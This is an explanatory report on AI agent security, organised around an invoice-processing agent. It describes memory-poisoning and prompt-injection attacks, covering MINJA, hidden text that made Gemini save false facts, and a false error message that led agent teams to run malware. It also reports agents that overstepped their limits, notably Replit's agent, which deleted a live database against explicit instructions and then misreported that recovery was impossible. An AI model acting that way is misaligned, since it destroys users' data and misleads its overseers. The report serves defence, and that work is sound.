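Dong and colleagues tested whether an ordinary user could poison an agent's memory without access to the database. Their attack, MINJA, works on agents whose users share a memory, such as a medical agent that looks up patients' records. The attacker asks about patient A and adds a false claim that A's data is now stored under patient B. The agent accepts the claim and saves the request with its reasoning. The attacker repeats the request several times, shortening the claim each time, while the agent copies the reasoning from its earlier records.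 Eventually the memory contains a normal question about patient A, paired with reasoning that leads to patient B. When a doctor asks about A, the software retrieves this record as an example, and the agent returns B's data.

Dong and colleagues tested a medical agent, a shopping agent and an agent that answers multiple-choice questions, all running on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. For each pair of victim and target, they mixed 10 or 15 attack requests with 30 or 50 unrelated ones. On average, 98.2% of the attack requests produced the false reasoning, and so did 76.8% of later questions about the victim. The rate for later questions ranged from 57% for patient identities to 98.9% for one version of the shopping agent.

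In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) dispute how well this would work in practice. They attacked a medical agent with 50 versions of the false claim about one pair of patients. On GPT-4o-mini, the attack succeeded 62% of the time when the agent's memory was empty, but less than 7% of the time when it already held six correct records, two of them about the victim. On a small Llama model, the success rate fell from 53% to zero.

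Correct records about the same patient compete with the false ones for a place in the prompt, so the result depends on how many records the agent retrieves. When Sunil and colleagues raised that number from three to ten, the attack succeeded 38% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 27% on Llama. They also chose records by counting the letters that differ between two requests, whereas Dong and colleagues mainly compared meanings. Dong and colleagues had found that increasing the number of ordinary requests could weaken the attack. Going from 25 to 100 cut success on patient identities from 69% to 31%, but success stayed above 80% in the other two settings they tested.

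Sunil and colleagues expect a hospital system with millions of records to be very hard to poison, although they tested only six records. For the invoice agent, years of correct notes about a supplier may offer some protection. They offer less against a message that the supplier has changed banks, because a change of bank would explain why the old notes no longer apply.

Zombie Agents is an attack in which malicious web pages lead an agent to store harmful instructions. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) argues that, against one common type of memory, the attack works only if the agent saves the same text hundreds of times, so software that removes duplicates would stop it.

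### Attacks on commercial assistants

Embrace the Red's 2025 *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* shows that a commercial product, Google's Gemini, can be vulnerable too. Gemini generally didn't use its memory tool while processing untrusted documents, so the attack waited for the user's next message. Hidden text in a document about Einstein made Gemini end its summary with an offer to say more and an instruction to save false facts if the user answered "yes", "sure" or "no". When the user answered, Gemini treated the instruction as the user's own request and recorded that the user was 102 years old and believed the earth was flat.

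Google rated the risk as low in likelihood and impact. Gemini also displays a notice when it saves a memory, so an attentive user can delete a false one. The invoice agent runs unattended, so a notice would do little good. Sotiropoulos and colleagues chose the Gemini attack as their example for ASI06, OWASP's entry on memory and context poisoning.

Companies have begun using a simpler method, hidden prompts that try to plant recommendations for them in assistants' memories. Over 60 days, Microsoft examined links in email traffic and found 50 such prompts from 31 companies, behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opens the user's assistant with a prewritten request to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source. All 31 were real businesses, including one security vendor. Free software lets any website add such a button.

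Microsoft counted attempts but did not report a success rate, noting that the effect varied between assistants and over time. Still, the findings suggest that a genuine supplier might also attack the invoice agent. The supplier could add a hidden line asking the agent to remember that its invoices always take priority, and the company's fraud checks would probably not look for that.

### What defences achieve in tests

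*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compared defences on ten models, using 1,227 cases of three types. In a direct attack, a single memory entry, such as a false address for a company's software service, is harmful by itself. A split attack spreads false information across several entries that each look harmless. A dormant entry, such as an instruction to send an outsider a copy of each month-end financial report, causes harm only in a particular situation.

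The table shows how often the agent gave the answer the attacker wanted.

| Defence | All cases | Direct | Split | Dormant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.6% | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% |
| Favour reliable sources at retrieval | 52.4% | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% |
| Check consistency before storing | 20.1% | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Have a language model judge each entry before storing | 17.8% | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% |
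| Combine several defences | 10.7% | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% |

Checks before storage work best against direct attacks, because the harm is visible in the entry. They can't account for how an entry will combine with later ones or what situation will trigger it. The combined defence lowered accuracy on harmless tasks only slightly, from 94.4% to 93.8%.

A remaining success rate of 10.7% is high when an attacker can send emails for free. Ten independent attempts at that rate would have about a 68% chance of succeeding at least once.

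Sunil and colleagues also found that a filter's behaviour can depend heavily on the model behind it. Their filter gave each candidate memory entry a trust score. With GPT-4o-mini, it rejected all 23 candidates, so the agent learned nothing. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151, including 54 malicious ones, and gave every accepted entry the highest possible score. These were single runs, but they show why a company should test a filter with both good and bad entries before relying on it.

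### Controls on memory and their costs

ASD's ACSC and its partners name memory as part of an agent's attack surface and ask operators to monitor the agent's "memory interactions", but none of their 22 groups of practices is about memory. Their general advice on checking inputs and restoring earlier versions applies, but an organisation has to work out for itself that a stored note is an input and that a backup of the agent should include its memory.

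PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI06*, a vendor's summary of OWASP's entry, lists the main defences as checking content before storage, separating memory by user and customer, scoring sources, reducing the weight of unverified entries over time, and having a person review high-risk uses of memory.

AWS recommends checking every route into an agent's memory. It warns that developers commonly check what users type but not tool results, messages from other agents or the merging of old notes. In support of this advice, Gao and colleagues found that attacks through tool results and other agents' messages succeeded more often than attacks through user input.

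The permission table for the invoice agent already limits each note to an invoice number and an outcome, with no bank details, so no email can get a false account into a note, however it is worded. The same rule prevents the agent from remembering that a supplier has promised a refund. The company could allow free-text notes if a clerk confirmed each one, as Embrace the Red recommends for Gemini. Confirming 1,000 notes a month at 30 seconds each would take more than eight hours, so clerks should probably confirm only unusual ones.

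**Recording sources.** The scaffolding can label each memory entry with its source email or tool result, the date, and whether a person has verified it. The model shouldn't write these labels, because a malicious email could contain instructions to name a false source. In tests by Gao and colleagues, favouring reliable sources helped greatly against split attacks but hardly at all against direct and dormant ones. Source records are more useful after an attack, when the company needs to know what to delete. They take little storage, but developers must preserve them each time the agent copies or combines notes.

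**Separating users and tasks.** MINJA requires the attacker and the victim to share a memory, so giving each user a separate memory blocks the basic attack. Dong and colleagues point out that an attacker could still take over the victim's account. The invoice agent's permissions already let it read only notes about the current supplier, so a false note about one supplier never affects payments to another. But the agent also can't apply what it learns from one supplier to the others. If a clerk corrects how it handles a tax rate, somebody has to add the correction to the standing instructions, or the agent will repeat the mistake with the next supplier.

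**Setting expiry dates.** An expiry date limits how long a false entry can cause harm, though Dong and colleagues note that an attacker can plant a false entry just before the victim uses the agent. If the agent stores a false account number again after each payment, each new note gets a new expiry date and the number never expires. The time limit should therefore run from the last time a person verified the information. Short limits also delete useful notes. If an insurer bills once a year, for example, the agent's notes on last year's dispute would be gone before the next bill arrives.

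Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* (2026) describes open-source software that OWASP offers as a reference implementation for ASI06. The software sits between the agent and its memory and scans for signs of prompt injection, secrets, personal data and entries of unusual size. The operator decides whether to allow, redact, quarantine or block each finding. The software also stores hashes of protected entries to detect changes made outside the normal route. These hashes can't detect false information that the agent itself stored, because they match the false text.

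A search for suspicious phrases would not flag a sentence such as "our account number is now". More flexible scanning can also miss attacks, and it raises false alarms. When Dong and colleagues asked GPT-4o to look for MINJA's exact trick, it caught 131 of 135 attack requests about patient identities but none of the 135 aimed at the shopping agent. When they asked it to flag any potential risk, it caught 53 of the shopping attacks but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless requests about patients, enough false alarms that a human reviewer would soon stop reading them.

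Memory Guard can restore an agent's memory from a snapshot taken before an attack, but this removes every correct note the agent has stored since the snapshot. AWS recommends keeping a history that software can add to but never overwrite, so that investigators can reconstruct what was in the agent's memory at any given time.

**Limiting what memory can authorise** is the control that most helps the invoice agent. *Memory security best practices*, documentation from the memory software company Zep, calls memory "evidence for a decision" and says it is never permission to act. It also tells developers to keep retrieved notes out of the system message, the part of the prompt that carries the developer's instructions, and warns that labelling the notes as data does not remove the risk. *Your Agent's Memory Is a Software Supply Chain*, from the agent software industry group AAIF, likewise argues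 that memory good enough to help write an explanation may not be good enough to authorise a change to a live system.

A payment tool that takes account numbers only from the supplier file follows this principle, and it protects against direct, split and dormant attacks. Some payments will be late, however, because the agent can't act on a genuine change of bank until a clerk has updated the file.

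*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that saving and retrieving more information improves agents' performance on long tasks but also gives attackers more opportunities. It also finds that existing defences against prompt injection only partly protect against memory poisoning. An agent that processes invoices needs little memory, so its owner can choose strict limits. The same limits would do much more harm to the work of a research assistant that builds on months of earlier work.

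### A false account found after 21 days

Suppose the company has not adopted these limits, and the agent still stores suppliers' bank details in its notes. On 1 March, a malicious email adds a false account to those notes. On 22 March, the supplier asks about its missing money. By then, at 1,000 invoices a month, the agent has handled about 700.

The company can search its bank records for the false account in minutes. If the supplier sends two invoices a week, the search finds about six payments, worth up to €30,000. But the search can't show whether the attacker also planted other accounts, or a note that some supplier's invoices need no purchase order. Without records of where each note came from, the company can't tell which ones the attacker planted, so it has to recheck all 700 invoices. At ten minutes each, this takes about 117 hours, or roughly three weeks of one clerk's time.

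With source records, the company can find the email behind the false entry and list every other note that came from the same sender. If the scaffolding also recorded which notes it retrieved for each invoice, the company can then look up the invoices the agent processed using any of those notes. If there are only six, rechecking them takes an hour. The attacker may also have used several email addresses, so the company should check any other bank details in memory that no person has verified.

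Rolling back to 1 March would remove the false account, but it would also remove about 700 notes on what the agent had done since. The agent might then try to pay old invoices again, and only the payment tool's check for duplicates would stop it. Source records let the company delete only the attacker's notes.

### Summaries that blend sources

Source records are less useful when an agent condenses its notes. Suppose the invoice agent merges 30 notes into one paragraph on how to handle suppliers. The paragraph's source record lists all 30, but if one was malicious, nobody can tell which sentence it influenced. If the agent reads that paragraph for every invoice, almost all of the 700 invoices may need rechecking.

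Summaries have some security benefit because they can leave out or weaken an attacker's text. Gao and colleagues found that attacks succeeded less often on a memory of summarised notes than on one that stored text intact. Attacks succeeded even less often on a memory that broke text into separate facts, which are also easier to trace to a source. A company that needs summaries can keep the original notes and rebuild the summary without any malicious ones, though this takes more storage and model calls.

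### Deletion and the duty to keep logs

Deleting a false entry usually works if the company finds every copy. In cases where an agent had given the attacker's answer, Gao and colleagues removed the planted entries and ran the agent again. The answer became correct in 96% of direct cases, 89% of split cases and 92% of dormant ones. But they knew exactly which entries to remove, and the agent had not had weeks to build on them. The invoice agent may have repeated the false account in later notes, summaries and messages to suppliers' agents. Old snapshots may contain it too, so an administrator who restores one for an unrelated reason could bring it back. Keeping a list of deleted entries and applying it to every restored snapshot would prevent this.

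Deletion also conflicts with the need for evidence. RAND's *Memory Management, Delete When Able, Encrypt or Purge Stored Prompts and Results* recommends disabling, encrypting or purging stored memory once nobody needs it, which keeps private data from leaking into later sessions. ASD's ACSC wants comprehensive logs of what agents do and human approval for any request to delete them. A company that immediately purges a poisoned memory entry may destroy the best evidence of how the attacker got in. The contract clause proposed for US government suppliers would require them to keep such evidence for at least 90 days.

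The company can mostly meet both demands by removing the entry from the agent's memory immediately and keeping an encrypted copy in an archive that the agent can't read. It should also move notes to this archive when they expire. Otherwise, a 14-day expiry would have erased the original false entry a week before the supplier called.

An archive doesn't resolve conflicts between legal duties to delete data and to keep it. For example, a note about a dispute might name an employee of the supplier, who may have a right under European data protection law to have personal data erased. Tax or contract rules, however, require the company to keep the record of the payment. Storing the name separately from the payment record lets the company delete the name and keep the record. If the agent has already combined both in a summary, the company may have to delete the summary and rebuild it.

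## Securing systems of several agents

A false note in the invoice agent's memory can reach other agents through the messages the invoice agent sends. The company already exchanges messages with suppliers' agents, and it could divide its own invoice work among several agents, each with fewer tools. Dividing the work would limit what any one agent can do, but each agent would have to rely on what the others report.

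### Common arrangements

| Arrangement | Example | What each agent relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator with helpers | A coordinator asks one agent to read the email, another to check the contract and another to pay | The coordinator relies on its helpers' reports, and they rely on its instructions |
| Pipeline | A reading agent passes the invoice details to a contract agent, which passes them to a payment agent | Each agent relies on the output of the one before it |
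| Peers | Several agents discuss an invoice in a shared chat | Every agent relies on messages from all the others |
| Different organisations | The invoice agent asks a supplier's agent for a delivery date | The company relies on an agent it can't inspect |

How agents are connected affects how far a fault can spread. A coordinator with eight helpers has eight connections to protect, whereas nine peers that can all write to one another have 36. But a compromised coordinator can mislead every helper. ASD's ACSC recommends strict controls wherever one agent hands work to another.

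### An A2A exchange step by step

A2A covers the last arrangement in the table. Its current version dates from 12 March 2026, according to the developer guide *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026). In August the protocol moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also hosts MCP. The foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations back A2A.

Suppose an invoice lacks a delivery date. The invoice agent's software looks for the supplier's Agent Card, a file that describes the supplier's agent and is usually kept at a fixed address on the supplier's website. The card lists the agent's skills, the web addresses where it accepts requests and the login methods it supports. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) explains that the card can also list the permissions each skill needs. The supplier could then let customers read delivery dates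 but not change orders.

The invoice agent's software obtains a credential outside A2A, for example through OAuth, and includes it in every request. It then sends a message asking for the date. The supplier's agent may answer immediately or create a task, which has an identifier and a state such as "working", "completed" or "rejected". By default, the sender waits until the task ends or the supplier's agent needs something.

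A task may pause because the supplier's agent needs a credential or a person's approval. The invoice agent can refuse, negotiate, or pass the request to a clerk or to another agent it is working for. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* recommends sending credentials directly to the agent that needs them, because every agent in a chain could otherwise read them. Ghumare adds that a pause for authorisation doesn't itself grant permission, and that a credential obtained during one pause may not cover later messages. A dishonest agent could still request a credential it doesn't need, so the company should have a person handle these requests.

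### What A2A requires and what it can't guarantee

| Subject | Required | Recommended | Left to each organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection | Encryption in live systems | The client checks the server's certificate | Which of the protocol's formats to use |
| Login | The server authenticates every request | Regular replacement of credentials | The login method |
| Access | The server checks authorisation for every operation | A documented access policy | Who may do what |
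| Agent Card | The server provides one | The client verifies a signature before trusting it | Whether to sign the card |
| Input | The agent validates every parameter | Limits on the size of messages and files | Whether to believe the content |

The certificate check should be mandatory. Without it, the invoice agent could exchange encrypted messages with an impostor. The access rule is also weaker than it looks, because each organisation defines its own boundaries. A supplier might comply with the rule while letting every logged-in customer see every other customer's tasks, which would expose those customers' orders.

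The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* presents signed cards as a feature of version 1.0, but signing is optional. A signature shows that nobody has changed the card since the holder of a particular key signed it, but not that the key belongs to the supplier. The signature can include the web address of the key for checking it, so a criminal could sign a false card and direct the invoice agent to the criminal's own key. The company should therefore get each supplier's key through a contact it already trusts.

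Ghumare describes two attacks on cards, both identified by the security company Palo Alto Networks. In one, a false card combines a trusted agent's description with the attacker's address, so the client sends its work to the attacker. In the other, which works like tool poisoning, the card's description contains a prompt injection.

A2A also treats the other agent as opaque, so the invoice company can't see its model, memory or tools. If the supplier's agent sends a properly authenticated message with a new bank account, the company knows which agent sent it but not whether a criminal has tricked that agent. The payment tool's rule on verified accounts therefore has to cover these messages too.

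### Forged messages, cascading failures and new agents

ASD's ACSC warns that attackers could alter, forge or replay messages between agents. For example, an attacker might copy a genuine "pay now" message from a queue and send it again the next day. The agencies recommend checking every message's integrity and freshness. The sender can sign each message together with a timestamp and a number it never reuses, and the receiver can reject any message with an invalid signature, an old timestamp or a repeated number. Mutual TLS protects only a direct connection, so a message that passes through a queue or another agent needs its own signature.

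These checks don't help if the attacker controls the agent that signs the messages. The Five Eyes agencies warn that one compromised agent can spread false information and exploit the trust of others. The payment agent should therefore look up the purchase order itself instead of accepting the contract agent's summary.

Errors can spread without an attacker. If three agents in a pipeline each handle 98% of invoices correctly, and their errors are independent, all three steps are correct for only 94.1% of invoices, which leaves about 59 of the 1,000 monthly invoices with at least one error. A single fault can do more damage. If an update made the reading agent drop decimal points from every invoice, a €48.00 bill would become one for €4,800. The payment tool would reject amounts larger than the purchase order, and the company could stop the whole pipeline after three such rejections in a row.

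Agents that create further agents make a system harder to control. If an agent creates three helpers and each new agent creates three more, four rounds add 120 agents. The scaffolding should treat creating an agent as a tool call, limit how many agents can exist, and give each one narrower permissions than its creator. The invoice agent does not need to create agents, so the company should not give it that tool.

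Sotiropoulos and colleagues name no incident or demonstrated attack for OWASP's entries on cascading failures and insecure communication between agents. Experiments provide better evidence of how an attack can pass from one agent to another.

### An attack disguised as an error message

*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) tested AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, three software frameworks for building teams of agents. A typical AutoGen team had a coordinator, agents that read files and web pages, an agent that wrote code and another that ran it.

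In the main test, a user asked the team of agents to look at a web page. The page led the team to download a file containing a false error message, which said the file could only be read by running it as a program. The agent that opened the file passed this message to the coordinator, which mistook it for a genuine status report and told another agent to run the file. The program then gave the attacker control of the computer.

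The researchers ran each version of the attack ten times, using GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two Gemini 1.5 models. The average success rate was between 45% and 64%, depending on the framework and how it coordinated the agents. Success rates for individual models ranged from 2% to 100%. For AutoGen, a simple average of the four models' rates is 67% to 77%, somewhat higher than the researchers' reported averages.

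Three older types of prompt injection succeeded at most 1% of the time. The teams of agents resisted obvious commands but followed an error message that seemed to explain how to finish the task. GPT-4o never ran the malicious program when a user directly asked it to, but teams built on GPT-4o ran it in 58% to 90% of the web tests.

A refusal by one agent didn't always stop the others. In one run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code, so the file-reading agent wrote some, with a comment saying not to execute it, and another agent executed it. In several other runs, the coding agent recognised the danger and added warnings to its output. But it reported success to the coordinator, which then told it to run the code.

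These models date from 2024, so the rates don't predict how often the attack would work today. Triedman and colleagues also didn't test existing defences against prompt injection. But the underlying weakness, that the coordinator treated a stranger's text as another agent's report, doesn't depend on a particular model. Splitting the invoice work into two sessions, with only four numbers passing between them, would keep such a message from the agent that pays.

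Some attacks also copy themselves from agent to agent. Triedman and colleagues summarise a 2024 study by Lee and Tiwari, in which self-copying prompts led teams of agents running on GPT-4o to take harmful actions more than 80% of the time. In a study by Cohen and colleagues, a malicious prompt spread through a simulated company's email assistants and extracted confidential data. The invoice agent's messages to suppliers' agents are limited to an invoice number and a status, which leaves no room for such a prompt.

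Newer work is closer to real use. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which Shapira and colleagues attacked agents in a live laboratory over several weeks and recorded agents complying with unauthorised requests and taking destructive actions.

### Teams that leave safety to someone else

Srinivasan and colleagues tested whether five of Anthropic's Claude models act as safely in a team as they do alone when there is no attacker. In each software test, they compared one agent with a team of nine running on the same model: a project manager and eight coding agents that each built part of a program.

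In one test, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases, and the business goal was to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000, and discharging one cost $500. The agents had to choose between the two goals, because catching 95% of the cases among the 100 test patients meant treating at least 27 of them, which raised the average cost to at least $1,445.

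Each model typically completed about 30 runs in each arrangement. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7, 35 with Opus 4.6, five with Opus 4.1 and one with Sonnet 4.6. In a second test, the agents built a program to recommend news articles without promoting misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap in this test, at three points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave by testing one of its agents alone, or by testing the team on a different task.

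The main explanation was diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to someone else. The researchers had a model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the complete program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. In the sepsis test, these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. The model had access to each run's outcome, which might have influenced its judgements, although it had to support them with exact quotations. In the news test, the behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

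Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems. A group chat helped some teams. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, an agent responsible for the whole program that could change any part of it. Across the five models, this combination raised the share of sepsis cases caught to 32 percentage points above the ordinary team's. A safety lead alone raised it by 26 points, and the specification alone by 15.

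Srinivasan and colleagues also gave teams of 11 or 12 agents ten consulting assignments, some of them unethical, such as helping a client avoid sanctions. Teams of Opus 4.1 agents wrote less ethical proposals than a single agent did, and adding an independent ethics lead removed the difference. For most other models, the difference between teams and a single agent was smaller.

The study covers only one company's models, and its safety score measures how agents balance two goals, not whether they resist attacks. The study still gives the invoice company a reason to make one agent responsible for the whole invoice and let that agent stop a payment. A criminal could trick that agent too, so the payment tool still needs its own limits.

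### Agreement among agents as a control

ASD's ACSC recommends requiring approval from several agents for moderate-stakes actions, and from a person as well for high-stakes actions. Approval by several agents gives less protection if they make the same mistakes.

Suppose three agents each judge 10% of invoices wrongly, and the company follows the majority. If their errors are independent, the chance that exactly two are wrong is 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 2.7%, and the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1%, so the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. If the agents always err on the same invoices, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, the same as a single agent.

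| Relationship between errors | Majority's error rate | Wrong decisions per 1,000 invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2.8% | 28 |
| Half of each agent's errors have a shared cause | 5.8% | 58 |
| Always on the same invoices | 10% | 100 |

Real models' errors are far from independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had made them. This suggests that buying models from three companies protects less than the independent case implies, though it doesn't give an error rate for invoices.

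An attack makes the problem worse, because all three agents read the same malicious email. Text that fools one may well fool the others, especially if they run on the same model. The Five Eyes agencies themselves warn that a compromised agent can exploit consensus mechanisms. If the agents can see one another's votes, one agent's false but persuasive explanation may also change the result.

The company could require all three agents to approve each invoice. If their errors were independent, they would all approve a bad invoice only 0.1% of the time. But if each agent wrongly rejected 10% of good invoices, at least one would object to 27.1% of them. A clerk would then review up to 271 invoices a month, which takes about nine hours at two minutes each.

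Giving the agents different information is more useful than adding votes. One agent could read the emailed invoice while another sees only the purchase order and the warehouse's delivery record, so hidden text in the email can't reach the second agent. If the comparison involves only numbers, ordinary software can do it more reliably than either agent.

### Threat modelling with MAESTRO and STPA

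In February 2025, the Cloud Security Alliance published MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk and Outcome), a framework for threat modelling, which means working out in advance how a system could cause harm. It divides a system into seven layers. A security team lists the threats in each layer, looks for attacks that cross layers, ranks the risks and chooses controls.

| Layer | A threat to the invoice system |
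|---|---|
| Foundation models | A model update makes the agent easier to trick |
| Data operations | An attacker plants a false note in memory |
| Agent frameworks | The coordinator accepts a false error message |
| Deployment and infrastructure | An attacker steals keys from the agent's server |
| Evaluation and observability | Separate logs hide the cause of a payment |
| Security and compliance | Nobody cancels a retired agent's access |
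| Agent ecosystem | An impostor publishes a supplier's Agent Card |

Some threats fit more than one MAESTRO layer. Ghumare reports that a MAESTRO analysis of A2A put false agent cards under agent frameworks, although they also fit the ecosystem layer. The choice of layer matters little as long as the team finds the threat.

The Five Eyes agencies recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed for complex systems such as aircraft. The Australian Cyber Security Centre argues that risks in agent systems often come from interactions between parts that each seem sound, so analysts who examine each part separately can miss them.

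STPA starts with the losses the company wants to prevent, such as paying a criminal, and the conditions that could lead to them. The team then draws a diagram showing who or what controls each part of the system and what information each part sends back. In the invoice system, a manager sets limits for the agent, the agent instructs the payment tool, and the bank reports completed payments. For each instruction, the team considers four ways it could become unsafe.

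| Problem with the instruction "release payment" | Possible harm | Resulting rule |
|---|---|---|
| The agent doesn't give it when needed | A supplier stops deliveries | Alert a clerk before an invoice is overdue |
| The agent gives it when it shouldn't | The company pays a criminal | Pay only verified accounts |
| The timing or order is wrong | Payment leaves before the goods arrive | Require a delivery record first |
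| It stops too soon or continues too long | A batch is half paid, or payments continue after a stop order | Record each payment and check for a stop order before the next |

Finally, the team works out how each problem could arise. The agent might pay too early because the warehouse's message was late, because another agent misread it or because an attacker forged it. An extension called STPA-Sec emphasizes attackers. Investigators can use a related method, CAST, to find the causes of past incidents.

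MAESTRO produces a list of threats that the company can assign to the teams responsible for each layer. STPA produces rules about actions, including rules to prevent harm that can occur without an attacker or a broken component. STPA takes more work because people first have to agree on who controls what. The agencies give no evidence that it finds more problems in agent systems than other methods do. For the invoice system, the company could reasonably use MAESTRO's layers as a checklist and apply STPA only to payments and changes to supplier records.

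### Agents with different owners

Suppose a criminal takes over a supplier's agent and uses it to falsely confirm a delivery, so the invoice agent pays €4,700 for goods that never arrive. The available guidance doesn't settle who should bear the loss. ASD's ACSC tells organisations to define legal accountability for agents in their policies, but the invoice company's policy doesn't bind its supplier. A2A also leaves this question to the parties.

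Investigators would have trouble reconstructing what happened across several companies, because each company keeps its own logs. The Five Eyes agencies recommend unified audit logs for all exchanges between agents, but don't explain how separate companies should share them. A2A gives each task an identifier that both sides can record, which would help match their logs. But A2A doesn't connect those logs to records of the tools each agent used, and Ghumare reports that developers complain about this gap.

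There is also no common way to withdraw trust from a compromised agent. The A2A specification prohibits clients from using revoked keys to verify agent cards, but each client has to find out for itself that a key has been revoked. A2A has no standard registry of agents where a supplier could post a warning. A supplier with 40 customers may have to contact each one, and some may keep using a stored copy of its old card. NIST's overlay for groups of agents might address some of these problems, but it is still only a proposal.

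Until shared rules exist, the company has to cover these points in its contracts. A contract could make the supplier responsible for messages its agent sends until the supplier reports a compromise, and require that report within an hour. It could also require both sides to record task identifiers and keep the logs for a set period. The invoice company should have its own switch that blocks one supplier's agent without affecting the others, and should test the switch before it is needed.

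## Placing human approval and keeping usable logs

Controls that depend on people, such as a switch that blocks a supplier's agent, work only if someone sees a reason to use them in time. Having a person approve every action would take too long. At 30 seconds each, a clerk would need 100 hours to approve the invoice agent's 12,000 monthly tool calls. The company therefore has to choose which actions a person checks beforehand and keep usable records of the rest.

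### Rating the actions

ASD's ACSC and its partners advise organisations to rate each action by its potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, then choose safeguards to match. They recommend human checks where an error could cause serious harm, such as resetting a system, sending data out of the network or deleting critical records. They provide no scale and don't explain how to combine the three ratings. The table shows one way to do it for the invoice agent, taking likelihood to mean the chance that an error or attack makes the action harmful.

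| Action | Impact | Likelihood | Can the company undo it? | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search contracts | Low | Low | Nothing to undo | No approval |
| Store a note | Low | Medium | Yes | Review a sample |
| Email a supplier | Medium | Medium | No | Standard replies only; review a sample |
| Pay up to €2,500 | Medium | Low | Rarely | No approval within a cumulative limit |
| Pay more than €2,500 | High | Low | Rarely | A clerk approves |
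| Change a supplier's bank details | High | High | The record, but not payments already sent | A clerk phones the supplier, then makes the change |

Likelihood is the hardest rating to estimate, because there are few figures on how often agents fail or attackers target them. Impact and reversibility should therefore decide whether an action needs approval, and likelihood can decide how thorough the check is. The company should rate an action's consequences as well as the action itself. For example, a clerk can restore an old account number in seconds but may never recover the money that went to the false one.

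The Five Eyes agencies want designers or operators, not the agent, to decide when an action needs approval. In the invoice system, the policy engine that checks each call can hold a payment until a clerk approves it. If the model made this decision, hidden text in an email could lead it to treat a payment as routine. The agent may still trigger a check that the rules don't require, for example when a price is unclear, but it should not be able to waive one.

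### The Replit database deletion

Instructing an agent to ask for approval does not prevent it from acting without approval. In July 2025, technology entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from Replit, a platform for building software, when it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). The project was under a freeze on changes, and the agent had explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. But it had the access needed to delete the data, and no control outside the model stopped it.

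An effective gate would have blocked the deletion at the database until a person approved it through a channel the agent couldn't use. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced other changes: automatic separation of development databases from live ones, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can only plan. Separation is the strongest of the three protections because it removes the agent's access to live data. The planning mode protects users only while it is switched on.

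The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but Lemkin recovered the data. According to The Stack, Replit's documentation already described a rollback feature that covered database changes. A company should test its recovery methods in advance and not rely on the agent that caused the damage to say whether recovery is possible.

Sotiropoulos and colleagues list the case under rogue agents, but OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), the revised threat guide, puts it under supply chain attacks. The guide attributes the case to poor separation between test and live systems and to tools that ran without a sandbox. This explanation is more useful than either label because an operator can fix both faults.

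### Supervision and reversal

Besides approval beforehand, ASD's ACSC recommends live monitoring with the power to interrupt a task, and auditing and reversal afterwards. A clerk could not realistically monitor every call the invoice agent makes. Its 12,000 calls over 21 eight-hour working days come to about 71 an hour, so the clerk would have to judge more than one a minute and do nothing else.

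Software can watch for exceptions instead, such as several refused payments in a row, and alert a clerk, who has only one case to examine. The company could also hold the day's payments until 16:00 so that a clerk could review the list of about 48 and cancel any that seemed wrong, though this would delay payments by a few hours.

The company can reverse changes to notes and database records well if it has backups that the agent can't delete. Bank transfers are harder to reverse, since the recipient may have moved the money, and an email can't be undone once someone has read it. The harder an action is to undo, the more the company needs a check or a delay beforehand.

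### Small payments that avoid the gate

Suppose 80 of the company's 1,000 monthly payments exceed €2,500, and 20 suppliers a month change their bank details. Checking each of these 100 requests for five minutes takes 8 hours and 20 minutes a month. That is a twelfth of the time needed to approve every tool call, even though the reviewer spends ten times as long on each request.

An attacker who knows the threshold can stay below it by splitting a €4,800 bill into two of €2,400. Even with a limit of ten payments an hour, the agent could make 80 payments in an eight-hour day without a clerk approving any of them, for a total of up to €200,000. The payment tool pays only verified accounts, so the most likely thief is a dishonest supplier or a criminal whose false account has already passed the check.

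A cumulative limit closes much of this gap. The payment tool could add up the payments made to each supplier without human approval over the past 30 days, and ask a clerk to approve any payment that would take the total above €5,000. A supplier that regularly bills more than this in small amounts would need a higher limit, which a manager should set in advance.

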